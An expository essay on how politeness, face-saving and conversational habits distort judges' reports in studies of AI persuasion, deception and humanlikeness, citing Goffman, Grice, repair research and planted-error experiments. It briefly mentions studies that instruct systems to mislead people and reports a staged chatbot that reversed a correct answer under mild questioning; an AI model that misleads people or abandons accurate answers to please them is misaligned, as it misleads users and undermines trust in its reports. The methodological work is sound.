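# Separating politeness from belief when people judge whether an AI deceived, persuaded or passed as human

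## What judges are asked, and what can come between belief and answer

Researchers who study how conversational AI systems affect people usually rely on what those people tell them. A participant, here called the judge, chats with a system or reads something it wrote, then rates an opinion, fills in a questionnaire or gives a verdict on the partner. Researchers cannot observe the judge's beliefs directly, so they infer them from these answers.

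Inferring belief from an answer can go wrong because people do not always say what they believe, sometimes out of politeness. A judge may agree with a chatbot to keep the conversation pleasant, or deny having fallen for a false claim because admitting it is embarrassing. Whether this happens often enough to change a study's result has to be tested, and the same answers can have other explanations. The judge may have missed the problem, actually believed the claim, or answered as the researcher seemed to want, which psychologists call a demand effect.

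### Persuaded, misled, deceived, judged human

In a persuasion study, researchers want to know whether the AI changed the judge's mind. Typically, the judge rates their agreement with a claim before and after the conversation, and the researchers take the difference. A judge counts as persuaded if the conversation changed what they believe or how firmly they believe it, whether or not the claim is true. Talking someone into a conspiracy theory is therefore persuasion, just as talking someone out of one is. A judge who expresses agreement they don't privately hold is going along rather than being persuaded, but the two look identical on a rating scale.

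In deception studies, a judge counts as deceived when a speaker intentionally leads them to a false belief. If the speaker's aim is unknown, "misled" is the safer word. The distinction matters more for AI systems than for people, since a chatbot can produce a false sentence for many reasons and its aims, if it has any, are hard to establish. "Deceived" is fair when a researcher has instructed a system to convince people of a wrong answer and it succeeds, but when a chatbot gets a date wrong and somebody believes it, the evidence supports only "misled".

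In humanlikeness studies, which descend from the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges answer the simpler question of whether their partner was a person or a machine. "Judged human" means only that the judge answered "a person", so unlike the other terms, it describes an answer rather than a belief. A judge who had no idea and had to pick one of two buttons may have judged the partner human without much belief either way.

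Nobody can knowingly hold a false belief, so a judge who is still deceived by an AI will sincerely say that it didn't deceive them. Researchers therefore have to use one of two other questions. They can ask whether the system said anything untrue, which invites an accusation, or they can reveal the falsehood first and then ask whether the judge had believed it, which calls for a confession. The pressures on the judge's answer differ between the two.

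### From statement to data

Between a system's statement and a number in a researcher's spreadsheet there are five steps:

1. The judge hears or reads the statement.
2. The judge notices something wrong with it, or does not.
3. The judge believes it, or does not.
4. The judge responds in the conversation.
5. The judge reports a judgement afterwards.

Researchers usually see only the response and the report. Real thinking is also less orderly than this sequence, since a judge may believe a claim at once and notice the problem ten minutes later, after the response but before the report. Whether people notice something odd about a claim also does not always show whether they believe it. They may notice that a claim is surprising and accept it anyway, and they notice nothing odd about claims they never take in.

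Suppose a chatbot tells a judge that Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school, which is a popular myth. The judge types "oh, interesting" and the conversation moves on. The judge doesn't object or begin a repair (a move such as "what do you mean?" that deals with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding). At least eight states of mind are consistent with this reply.

| What was going on | Noticed a problem? | Believes the claim? | Candid answer later to "Did it tell you anything false?" |
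|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was skimming and typed something automatic | No | Formed no view | Not that I noticed |
| The claim was new and the judge accepted it | No | Yes | No |
| The judge had believed the myth for years | No | Yes, from before | No |
| The claim seemed odd, but the judge assumed the chatbot would know | Yes | Yes | No |
| The judge was unsure and meant to look it up | Yes | Undecided | Possibly |
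| The judge knew better and did not want to show the chatbot up | Yes | No | Yes |
| The judge was fairly sure it was wrong but feared looking ignorant or pedantic | Yes | Mostly not | Probably |
| The judge knew better and wanted to get on with the task | Yes | No | Yes |

Only two of these judges were being polite, the one who spared the chatbot and the one who feared looking foolish. A third also let it pass, meaning that they carried on after a doubtful turn without raising it, but did so to get on with the task and not to protect anyone's feelings. The chatbot misled the judge who had not heard the claim before and the judge who deferred to its knowledge. It did not mislead the judge who already believed the myth, though that judge ended the conversation with the same false belief.

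A candid answer to the later question would distinguish some of these cases. It would not show whether a judge already held the belief before the conversation or formed it during it, though a question asked beforehand could. It also would not show why a judge who knew better had kept quiet. The last column assumes that judges answer candidly, but a judge who did not want to embarrass the chatbot in conversation may not want to do so on the questionnaire either.

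### Face, politeness and cooperation

In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) defined face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the stance that others take him to have adopted in an encounter. Face is the public standing that people try to protect in conversation, and Goffman expected them to protect the other person's as well as their own. Each participant therefore usually accepts how the others present themselves. Goffman called this acceptance "working" because people typically go along with judgements they do not share. For example, a companion pretends not to see somebody stumble, or a reluctant customer buys from a street salesman because refusing would make the salesman look foolish. A judge who does not challenge the Einstein story may be doing what the customer did. But Goffman insisted that studying face-saving does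 not reveal why people follow its rules, since pride, affection, moral scruple and fear of hostility can all lead to the same tact. He also noted that people who will never meet again are freer to suffer humiliation, and most laboratory conversations are between such people. Because he argued from observation and anecdote, his essay gives good reason to look for tact in a judge's reply but does not show how much to expect.

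In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) built a general theory of polite speech around face, based on detailed study of English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Positive face is, roughly, the want to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the want to act without interference. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. According to eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a set of teaching materials on the theory, contradiction, disagreement and criticism threaten the hearer's positive face, while an apology threatens the speaker's own. Admitting to having been fooled seems to threaten the speaker's face in a similar way. Speakers can choose how openly to say something face-threatening. The judge could have corrected the chatbot flatly ("That's a myth"), warmly ("I love that story, shame it isn't true"), apologetically ("Sorry to be a pedant, but are you sure?")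 or by a hint ("Funny, I'd read that he was good at maths"). The judge could also have left out the correction, in which case the transcript would show no trace of doubt.

Politeness, on this approach, is saying or withholding something to protect someone's face. Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, would object to the label. They argue that the tradition of Brown and Levinson describes the softening of face threats in general, and that what counts as polite is for the people in the conversation to work out, not for an analyst to predict. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the words "oh, interesting" alone that the speaker is being polite, since they may be no more than what anybody would say at that point. Whatever it is called, the wish to protect face is the motive that would pull a judge's answer away from the judge's belief.

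Cooperation is a separate idea, which the philosopher Paul Grice gave its standard form in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People in a conversation recognise some common purpose or direction, however loose, and expect each other to contribute what it requires at each stage. Grice called this expectation the cooperative principle and set four groups of maxims under it. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). The principle helps explain how people understand more than the words say. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, the other replies "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes", and both understand that the milk has run out and that more is coming. Davies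 also cautions that readers often confuse "cooperation", a technical term in Grice, with everyday helpfulness. Grice also distinguished the cooperative maxims from politeness, mentioning "Be polite" as an example of a different sort of maxim, social or moral in character, that people also normally observe.

The cooperative principle can explain the same reply from a judge in more than one way. A judge who presumes that the partner is observing the maxim of Quality has a reason to believe the Einstein story, which is how a quiet violation of the maxim can mislead. The reply may then reflect real belief rather than politeness. Cooperation can also lead a judge who doubts the story to keep quiet for the sake of the task. Grice observed that people tacitly expect an exchange to continue in a suitable style unless both sides are content to stop. However, he gave up the idea of basing the whole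 principle on a quasi-contract of this kind, because quarrels and letters fit it badly.

A judge who knows the story is a myth but replies "oh, interesting" falls short of Grice's maxim of Quantity, because the judge has withheld information the partner could have used. The reply doesn't break the maxim against falsehood, since a myth can be interesting. However, the partner may take it as acceptance of the story, and so may a researcher who later reads the transcript.

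*The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* connects the two traditions. It reads Brown and Levinson as extending Grice's cooperation from exchanging information to maintaining face, so that speakers work together to preserve each other's standing. That may well be right as theory, but it still helps to keep the motives apart when interpreting a judge's answer, because they lead to different expectations. A judge who stays quiet to finish the task should do so whoever the partner is, while one who stays quiet to spare the partner has much less reason to do so once convinced that the partner is a machine with no feelings to hurt.

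### Which way the answers lean

Politeness does not always make a judge's answers more favorable to the AI. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, describe a family of models in which a speaker balances three goals: being accurate, making the listener feel good, and appearing both kind and honest. For example, someone might balance these goals by telling a friend that a poem "wasn't terrible". The same account can be extended to a judge, and the two social goals can push the judge's answers in opposite directions.

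Judges who care about the speaker's feelings are less likely to say that it told them something false or that its argument failed to move them. They are also less likely to call it a machine if they think it might be a person. The system then looks more persuasive and more humanlike than it was. In a deception study, the effect depends on how researchers use the answers. The system will look too honest if they count accusations to measure its honesty, and too good at misleading people if they assume that every judge who made no accusation believed it.

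Pride makes judges less likely to admit that a system fooled or swayed them, which makes the system look weaker than it was. Judges who believed the Einstein story may say, once they learn the truth, that they had doubts all along. Judges whose opinions moved may prefer to think that no chatbot could have moved them. Judges who would be embarrassed to mistake a machine for a person have a reason to answer "machine" whenever they are in doubt.

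Two honest studies of the same conversations could report very different numbers of believers. Suppose that 40 of 100 judges believe the Einstein story and 60 know it is false. One research team asks, "Did the chatbot tell you anything false?" All 60 who know should say yes, but 15 say no to spare the chatbot. If the team counts everyone who said no as a believer, it gets 55, which is 15 too many. A second team reveals the myth and asks, "Did you believe it?" All 40 believers should say yes, but 10 say no to protect themselves, so the team counts only 30.

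Wording can also set politeness toward the chatbot against the judge's wish to save face. A yes to "Did the chatbot deceive you?" accuses the chatbot and admits to having been fooled, so both motives make a yes less likely. A yes to "Did you see through it?" still accuses the chatbot but flatters the judge, so the motives have opposite effects. These effects might cancel out in the average, leaving the total roughly right even though many individual answers are wrong.

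A judge who wants to help the researcher can shift the results in either direction, depending on what the judge thinks the study is for. Such a judge may report more deception than there was if they think the study is about the dangers of AI, or less if they think the researchers built the chatbot and hope it does well. The researcher cannot tell from the answer alone what the judge thought the study was for.

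## How conversation lets mistakes pass without challenge

People often let mistakes pass in conversation, as the judge did who answered the Einstein myth with "oh, interesting". They would probably do so even if nobody had any face to protect, because dealing with a mistake delays the rest of the conversation. Most of the research on this comes from conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that records everyday talk and transcribes it in detail, including the pauses. This research gives a reason to expect silence even from judges who are neither fooled nor being polite.

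### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks gave the standard account of repair in 1977 in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, based on a large collection of taped conversations. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because much of what they found involved no mistake, as when a speaker searches for a name or rephrases a correct sentence. Many mistakes also went unrepaired. In one transcript, a cosmetics saleswoman says "which is the newest fragrances" and the customer answers "uh huh" without correcting her.

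A repair starts when either person in a conversation signals a problem and ends when either person fixes it or gives up. Suppose Ana suggests to Ben that they visit the Louvre on Tuesday, when she means Wednesday.

| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | How it might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | "Let's go Tuesday, I mean Wednesday." |
| Ben | Ana | Ben asks "Tuesday?" and Ana says "Sorry, Wednesday." |
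| Ana | Ben | Ana says "Let's go on, oh, what's the day with the late opening?" and Ben says "Wednesday." |
| Ben | Ben | "No, Wednesday." |

All four happen, but speakers correct themselves far more often than other people correct them. Schegloff and colleagues traced this to the order in which people get chances to correct a slip. Ana can catch hers while she is still talking, or in the short gap after she finishes. Ben gets a turn only after that, and if he doesn't use it to correct her, Ana has one more chance in the turn after his. Listeners rarely interrupt to start a repair. They tend to wait until the speaker has finished, and often a little longer, which gives the speaker extra time to notice the slip.

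When listeners do step in, they mostly point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even if they plainly know the answer. One man in the recordings says he likes the waiter over there, his friend asks "Wait-er?", and he replies "Waitress, sorry". Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and many of the corrections they do make are hedged ("Quail, I think") or are jokes. The researchers had limited evidence of one apparent exception. Adults seem to correct children more freely, and the same may be true of anyone who is still learning.

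Some of this is probably tact. But the "preference" in the paper's title is a technical term for where corrections come in a conversation and what shape they take, and according to a footnote it does not refer to anyone's motives. The paper also includes an explanation for missing corrections that does not involve feelings. A listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, and people in that position overwhelmingly answer. If Ben realises that Ana means Wednesday, he can start talking about tickets. On this view, listeners hedge their corrections because they hold up the conversation only when they are really uncertain.

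### Why disagreement comes late

Ana may mean what she said and wrongly believe that the Louvre opens on Tuesdays. In that case Ben understands her, and telling her she is wrong is disagreement rather than repair. A judge who hears a fluent false claim from a chatbot is usually in Ben's position. Disagreement and repair do overlap, since Schegloff and colleagues observed that speakers often hear a correction as a disagreement, and that people regularly use a query such as "Tuesday?" to signal that a disagreement is coming.

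Sacks and another conversation analyst, Anita Pomerantz, found that people tend to agree at once and plainly, but delay disagreement with a pause, a "well" or some partial agreement. The delay gives the other person time to back down. In one of Sacks's examples, someone asks whether a place has a good cook, hears only silence, and adds "Nothing special?", which the other person can agree with. Conversation analysts call this pattern the preference for agreement, where "preference" again means a pattern in the talk, not a wish to please. An exception is self-criticism, which listeners usually hurry to disagree with.

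A pause before "oh, interesting" may therefore be the start of an objection that the person never voiced. In a typed conversation, the chatbot receives no record of the pause, and a researcher cannot find it in a transcript without timestamps. Typing removes the mildest signs of doubt and leaves only the objections that people write out.

### One mistake, turn by turn

Ana says, "Let's do the Louvre on Tuesday, it'll be quiet." She doesn't stop halfway and she adds nothing in the half-second after she finishes, so she has passed up her first two chances to correct herself.

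Ben, who knows that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, now has his main opportunity to correct Ana. He could ask "Tuesday?" or "Isn't it shut on Tuesdays?", or tell her outright that it is. Instead, he pauses briefly and says, "Mm, and we could have lunch round there," letting the mistake pass. He may have paused to let Ana reconsider, or because he was thinking about lunch.

Ben's reply gives Ana her last chance to notice the mistake, because it shows her how he took the suggestion. If he had said "But I thought you wanted to go inside", she would have known that something was wrong. But she notices no problem and says, "Perfect." According to Schegloff and colleagues, nearly all repairs start within these three turns. Ben can still raise the problem on Monday evening with the opening hours on his phone, but he will have to reopen a subject they have both treated as settled.

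The transcript doesn't show why Ben kept quiet, just as "oh, interesting" didn't show what the judge was thinking. Ben may have misheard "Tuesday" as "Thursday".

The phrase "let it pass" comes from Harold Garfinkel, the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life. He meant that listeners leave an unclear remark alone and wait for something later to clear it up. This is reasonable given what Garfinkel thought people assume about each other. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) summarises these assumptions: the other person is competent and sincere, could explain a remark if asked, and would help to sort out any trouble. Listeners therefore assume that an odd remark makes sense until the problems accumulate.

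The linguist Alan Firth later found the same habit in English-language phone calls between Danish exporters and customers abroad. In his best-known example, a customer complains that some cheese is "blowing", meaning that it has gone off. The exporter says "I see, yes", and only when the customer asks what they should do about it does he admit he doesn't know what the word means. He could let it pass until he needed to understand it to reply. Many conversations in AI studies never reach such a point, because the judge has no practical problem to settle with the other party and will leave the chat in ten minutes.

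### How often people do stop to ask

People do often ask what somebody meant. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, including Icelandic, Lao and Argentine Sign Language. Listeners sought clarification 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language they used the same three basic methods: an open request ("Huh?"), a request about one part of the turn ("Who?"), and a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They generally chose the most specific method they could. The estimated chance that a listener would use an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions and rose above 75% when there was noise, people talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else.

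Repair is similar across languages, so it probably isn't just a product of English speakers' manners. *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus* (Moerman, 1977) had already reported that repair in several Tai dialects followed the English pattern.

However, the figure of one repair every 1.4 minutes comes from families and friends, who may query each other more freely than strangers in a laboratory do. It also includes requests for clarification, which are easier to make than objections to a false claim. Most importantly, Dingemanse and colleagues could count only the troubles that people raised, so their data cannot show what share of mistakes listeners leave unchallenged.

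### Two meanings of accommodation

Researchers sometimes say that people "accommodate" a machine, which can mean two things. In sociolinguistics, the word usually means adjusting to a partner's way of speaking, for example by matching their accent, speed or choice of words. In ordinary English, it can also mean making allowances, such as by overlooking a strange remark or assuming that it must have made sense.

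People adjust their speech a good deal when they talk to machines. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied recordings of museum visitors talking with a robot called Pepper in 2022 and of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025. Both groups shaped their talk around the risk of anything they said aloud triggering another reply. Other studies they review found that people timed their speech for when a robot could hear them, or adopted a simplified "robot speak".

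People adjust how they talk to suit what they think a partner can handle, and they can start before anything has gone wrong. They make allowances when something has gone wrong, or seems to have. One judge might type in clipped keywords and still challenge every error, while another chats as if to a friend and overlooks them all. A researcher who calls both adjusting and making allowances "accommodation" could easily take clipped typing as a sign that the judge was letting errors pass. Neither habit shows that the judge believed what the machine said.

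### Asking a chatbot what it means

If people keep quiet to spare a partner's feelings, they should speak up more once they know that the partner is a machine. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, ran an experiment that bears on this, although they were studying how hard people work to reach an understanding. They had 108 adults talk for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot prone to non sequiturs. Half read its replies on a screen. The other half sat opposite a woman who spoke the replies aloud as she received them through an earpiece. In each group, the researchers told some people beforehand that the words would come from a chatbot and told the others nothing about it.

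The researchers then looked at what people said after each of 3,612 chatbot turns. Telling people about the chatbot cut the odds that they would start a repair by 41%, and putting the replies on a screen cut the odds by 32%. A cut in the odds means a smaller percentage cut in the share of turns. If uninformed people had started a repair after 20 of every 100 turns, a 41% cut in the odds would reduce that to about 13. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 14% to 59% for telling people and 3% to 52% for the screen.

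By contrast, when Cleverbot queried something people had said, they made a real attempt to explain about 84% of the time. The experiment found no reliable effect of what people had been told about their partner or of whether they talked through a screen, but with only 210 such queries it could have missed a modest one. When people queried something Cleverbot had said, it repaired the misunderstanding about 22% of the time.

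People asked fewer questions when they knew their partner was a machine, but they would have asked more if tact had been holding their questions back. There are two possible reasons for this that don't involve politeness. Corti and Gillespie think people make less effort with a partner they don't believe has a point of view. People who knew about the chatbot may also have had an explanation for the nonsense already, so they didn't need to ask for one.

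The result doesn't rule out politeness as a reason people let other kinds of trouble pass, though. Asking "What do you mean?" treats the partner as someone who meant something, and it is much less of an affront than saying "That's false". Cleverbot's lines were mostly baffling, whereas the lines that matter in a deception study are clear but wrong.

People can also suspect that they are talking to a chatbot when researchers haven't mentioned one. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which 14 of 21 people who chatted on a screen, with no mention of a chatbot, said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a computer. Only 3 of 20 said so after a face-to-face conversation. Some of the uninformed people in the repair experiment must have had the same suspicion, at least among those who used the screen.

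The transcripts in the thesis include examples of people letting irrelevant replies pass without challenge. One person asked about a recent strike on the London Underground, got a reply about a celestial being with powers of divine intervention, and answered, "Fair enough." Another asked Cleverbot to explain a remark, and it said instead that it wanted to eat a cookie. The person answered, "You can eat it if you want, but give me one as well." In every version of the experiment, when Cleverbot failed to explain itself, people on average went along with its new line of conversation more than half the time.

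The wish to get on with things can also put false answers into a researcher's data. Erdal describes a study by Stommel and colleagues in which the robot Pepper gave 36 elderly people a spoken health survey, with more than 300 misunderstandings. One participant answered a question with "a ten" and got no response, then tried "ten", which the robot took for "naught". When the robot asked again, the participant said "nine", giving up on the accurate answer and settling for one that would move the survey along. The recorded answer was not what the participant believed, even though nobody needed to be spared embarrassment.

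### When the user has to do the repairing

When people talk to each other, they share the work of repairing misunderstandings. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that ChatGPT leaves that work to its users, illustrating this with conversations they staged with GPT-3.5, an early version. They told it that Zara was taller than Bill and then asked how tall "Sara" was. It replied that it had no information about Sara, without asking whether the name was a typo, although it had just treated "Mandi" and "Mandy" as the same person. They also told it that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". The chatbot responded with sympathy about the violin. When they then mentioned pieces of glass, it switched to talking about a broken bottle without indicating that it had changed its interpretation.

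Questioning the chatbot's answers did not reliably correct them. Pütz and Esposito asked it whether 9791 was a prime number, which it is. The chatbot said no and offered the irrelevant fact that 97 times 101 is 9797. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and said that 9791 was prime. When they asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and went back to its original mistake. They add in a footnote that it later returned to the right answer and stuck to it.

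These exchanges show how a conversation can go wrong if one side never asks what the other meant. Because they are few, staged and from a system now long out of date, they don't show how often current chatbots behave like this. If the chatbot never asks, misunderstandings come to light only when the judge raises them, and a judge who has seen it change its answer twice under mild questioning may see little point in raising the next one. Long replies add to the problem because a chatbot can make a dozen claims in one reply, and a judge who wants to continue the conversation will take up one or two at most.

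Still, people do challenge chatbots, sometimes at length. For a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Erdal searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and found 24 in which the user recognised an error and kept returning to it. When the chatbot said that the asteroid Perdix had the number 11195, one user asked "isn't it 8758 not 11195?", the kind of softened correction that people give each other. The chatbot conceded without explaining the mistake, and the user then asked whether it had hallucinated. Other users asked questions they already knew the answer to, apparently as a test, or complained.

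These 24 conversations show that users sometimes challenge a chatbot's errors, but they cannot show how often. Erdal searched for conversations containing words such as "wrong" and "actually", or repeated apologies from the chatbot, and kept only those in which the trouble lasted several turns. This method left out users who noticed an error and said nothing, and those who corrected the chatbot once and moved on.

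Researchers can easily miss a user's doubts about a chatbot's answer. One user asked ChatGPT for a paragraph about a Canadian court case, and it described a woman whom doctors had sterilised without her consent. The user typed the name of the case again, got much the same story, and left without comment. Within half a minute, somebody at the same internet address, presumably the same person, made the same request in a new conversation. This time ChatGPT described a girl whose parents refused blood transfusions. Less than two minutes after leaving the first conversation, the user replied that this was incorrect and that the case concerned the right to withdraw medical care. A researcher who had only the first conversation would find no objection in it. The user may have looked the case up before objecting, but repeating its name suggests some doubt from the start.

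### How much silence tells a researcher

When a judge lets a turn pass unchallenged, it shows that the judge was able to carry on, or chose to. How strongly it also suggests belief depends on how often people who know better speak up. Suppose that 50 of 100 judges believe a false claim and 50 know it is false. The believers have no reason to object. If only 5 of the 50 who know better keep quiet, 91% of the 55 silent judges are believers, so silence is a good sign of belief. If 40 of them keep quiet, only 56% of the 90 silent judges are believers, which is little more than the 50% among all judges.

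The evidence above suggests that many judges could notice an error but say nothing, particularly when the error is trivial or they want to finish a task. None of these studies measured how many do so when a fluent chatbot makes a clearly false claim. To measure this, a researcher has to plant errors that the judges can recognise and then find out separately who noticed them.

The judge's next turn can give a little more evidence of what the judge believes. A reply that builds on the claim is somewhat better evidence of belief than a bare "okay", though it may just be playing along, as it was for the person who asked for a cookie. If Ben buys a non-refundable train ticket to Paris for a day trip on Tuesday, he very probably thinks the museum will be open. An explicit objection is usually good evidence of doubt, but "Huh?" may mean only that the judge didn't follow.

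## Failing to notice trouble versus noticing and saying nothing

Judges can keep quiet about an error out of politeness only if they have noticed it. Most people assume that noticing is easy. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) asked 20 students and professors to imagine that someone in a conversation suddenly starts talking as if to a different person. All 20 thought the original conversation partner would notice.

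Galantucci and Roberts then recreated this in the laboratory. Later, with Benjamin Langstein, they tried two other kinds of planted error, meaning a false or incoherent line that researchers deliberately put into a conversation. In all three experiments, many people reported nothing wrong, even when they answered in private and were offered money for the right answer.

### Crossed conversations

In the first experiment, 40 students in separate rooms chatted in pairs by instant message for 15 minutes. Each pair discussed a cartoon of five famous people. Half the pairs looked for differences in colour between their two copies, and the other half discussed which of the five they would most and least like to spend a day with. The researchers always ran two pairs at once, with different cartoons, and told neither pair about the other. Four times during the chat, for 30 seconds each time, the software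 sent people's messages to a member of the other pair. Incoming messages still appeared under the label "Partner".

People sometimes smoothed over the confusion without knowing it. In one published excerpt, a participant received the stray remark "she looks like a singer" and asked who looked like one. The question went to the participant's real partner, who had never mentioned a singer. The partner replied that Cleopatra seemed to have a makeshift microphone in her hand, and didn't ask what the question meant.

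After the chat, each participant answered five questions on the computer. The first four asked how the conversation had gone, whether it went smoothly, whether there had been any trouble communicating and whether anything seemed unusual. For the fifth, the researchers told participants that half of them had received some messages meant for somebody else and half had not, asked which group they were in and offered $3 for a correct answer. In fact, the researchers had crossed everybody's conversations.

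The researchers set aside six people whose last answer contradicted all their earlier ones. Of the other 34, 21 (62%) said they were in the crossed group and 13 said they were not. With so few people, 62% is not reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. Some of the 21 probably guessed. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 20 new people and no crossings, six (30%) still said they were in the crossed group, perhaps because people expect tricks in psychology experiments.

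The crossings may also have been hard to spot. To check, the researchers gave the transcripts to four displaced judges, who had taken no part in the conversations. The judges misclassified only five of the 40 crossed transcripts, but they were looking for crossings, had unlimited time and did not have to keep up a conversation. When the researchers excluded participants whose transcripts had been misclassified or contained no clear sign of a crossing, the share who reported a crossing rose only to 69%.

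### Inserted lines and spoken nonsense

Because crossing two conversations produces a different muddle each time, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, wrote the odd lines themselves for better control. They had 80 students chat in pairs about photographs of six famous people, and replaced one message from each student with a fake. For half the students, the fake message named someone who was not pictured, as in "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me". For the other half, it implied the wrong gender for the sender, so that a man the student had met just before the chat appeared to write "women like me".

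The students then answered the same sort of $3 question. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone that a message had been inserted and asked them to find it in the transcript. Of the 53 people who had said there was an inserted message, 11 could not place it within three lines, so they had probably guessed. One person had given the right answer because his partner mentioned watching the film *Inglourious Basterds*. Of the 26 people who had called the conversation normal and then searched the transcript, 12 found the line. Those 12 may have noticed it during the chat and thought nothing of it, or spotted it only on rereading.

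In the third experiment, reported in *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016), 30 students each talked face to face with a confederate, a person secretly working for the researchers. Each pair had to rank five playful questions, such as whether they would rather live in a tree or a cave, by how funny and how hard the questions were. At least eight minutes in, while the student was silent, the confederate clearly said, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which linguists use as an example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. A minute later, an experimenter stopped the conversation and took the two to separate rooms. For the $3 question, students now had to say whether they had been in the group that heard a nonsensical sentence.

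Only 10 of the 30 said yes. The 20 who said no rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10 on average. The researchers then asked the 10 who said yes to pick the sentence out of a list with 20 other nonsensical ones, and just one person could.

The table gives the results of all three experiments, without the people whose answers the researchers judged unreliable.

| Planted error | People counted | Reported it | Did not |
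|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed chats while finding colour differences | 19 | 11 (58%) | 8 |
| Crossed chats while talking freely | 15 | 10 (67%) | 5 |
| Inserted line naming an absent person | 35 | 20 (57%) | 15 |
| Inserted line with the wrong gender | 33 | 22 (67%) | 11 |
| Nonsense spoken face to face | 30 | 10 (33%) | 20 |

### Why politeness explains few of the misses

The people who missed the errors had little reason to be polite by the time they answered. Their partner was in another room. According to the question, the researchers were responsible for the odd messages and half of all participants were in the affected group, so reporting one did not criticise the partner. Politeness would also have cost them money. Somebody who was 90% sure of having seen a stray message could expect $2.70 from saying so and 30 cents from denying it.

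A wish to help the researcher doesn't explain the misses well either. The false reports in the control group suggest that people leaned towards saying something strange had happened, which would make errors look easier to notice than they were.

The $3 question, though, pays for a correct answer rather than an honest one, so a person who noticed nothing but suspects a trick does best by saying yes. It also tests only what people report afterwards. Those who did notice may have kept quiet during the conversation, and their answers don't reveal whether tact was the reason.

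### Forgetting, guessing and sociable attention

Someone can also notice an odd line, dismiss it and forget it before the questionnaire. In the crossed chats, the first crossing could happen as much as 12 minutes before the questions. Roberts and colleagues think that nine of the ten people who reported the nonsensical sentence had forgotten it within minutes, because sentences without a coherent meaning are hard to remember.

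They may be right, but guessing fits those ten answers nearly as well. If ten people each pick one of 21 sentences at random, the chance that at least one is right is about 39%. The share who said yes (33%) is also close to the 30% rate of false reports in the crossed-chat control group, and the researchers describe no face-to-face control group to compare it with. But all ten had said something earlier in the questionnaire that fitted a yes, so they were probably not all guessing blindly.

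Politeness can also affect answers through forgetting. Someone who is puzzled by a line but says nothing, to keep things pleasant, may well forget it sooner than someone who stops to ask about it. When later asked the paid question, they can truthfully say that nothing unusual comes to mind, even though politeness may have helped cause that answer.

The researchers' explanation is that much conversation exists to build and maintain relationships. They suggest that people may therefore miss that the talk makes no sense because they are attending to whether it is friendly, notice but not query it because they don't want to spoil the mood, or forget it because it never mattered to them. Only the second is politeness as defined here. In the first case, people haven't noticed a problem, so they have nothing to withhold.

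The evidence for this explanation is thin. If it were right, people should miss the most odd lines face to face, where social pressure is greatest, and the fewest when the line concerns something socially important, such as the partner's gender. The results fit both predictions, but the difference between the two kinds of inserted line could easily be chance, and people may miss more face to face because listeners, unlike people typing, can't look back at the text on a screen.

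A researcher should be able to distinguish not noticing, forgetting and withholding by varying when they ask. Someone who is withholding will keep quiet in front of the partner but should report the error once the partner has gone. Someone who forgets would have reported it if asked immediately, but not ten minutes later. Someone who never noticed has nothing to report at either time, though they may spot the error when rereading.

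People do sometimes notice a mistake and say nothing. *We're running out of fuel*, a paper on why misunderstandings go unrepaired, gives the example of a café customer who orders English breakfast tea. The server asks "That was Earl Grey?", and the customer answers "Right." The customer could hardly have missed the mistake, but the paper offers several explanations besides concern for face: the customer may not have cared which tea came, may have thought a correction wasn't worth the effort, or may have decided that Earl Grey sounded better.

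Some people seem to fall between noticing and not noticing. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and the researchers then secretly swapped some of their choices. Thirty-nine people detected none of their four swaps. But some people who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they may have retained something of that choice. A yes-or-no question about noticing would count them only as having missed the swap.

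### When people need to get it right

People can be much more alert to trouble when a task depends on understanding each other. In *Are People Sensitive to Problems in Communication?*, Micklos, Walker and Fay (2020) had 44 pairs communicate by text chat for 72 rounds, taking turns to describe an abstract shape for their partner to identify. The people identifying the shapes were less confident in the rounds that went wrong, so they had some sense of when they had misunderstood. Pairs also did worse in rounds where somebody asked for clarification, which suggests that people asked when there was real trouble.

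This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. Micklos and colleagues studied descriptions that were hard to understand, and a person who has to choose a shape soon finds out whether a description is good enough. They planted no irrelevant lines, so their results don't show whether the same people would have noticed one. Having a task is not always enough. Galantucci and Roberts's students who needed accurate information to find the colour differences reported the crossings no more often than the students who were just talking.

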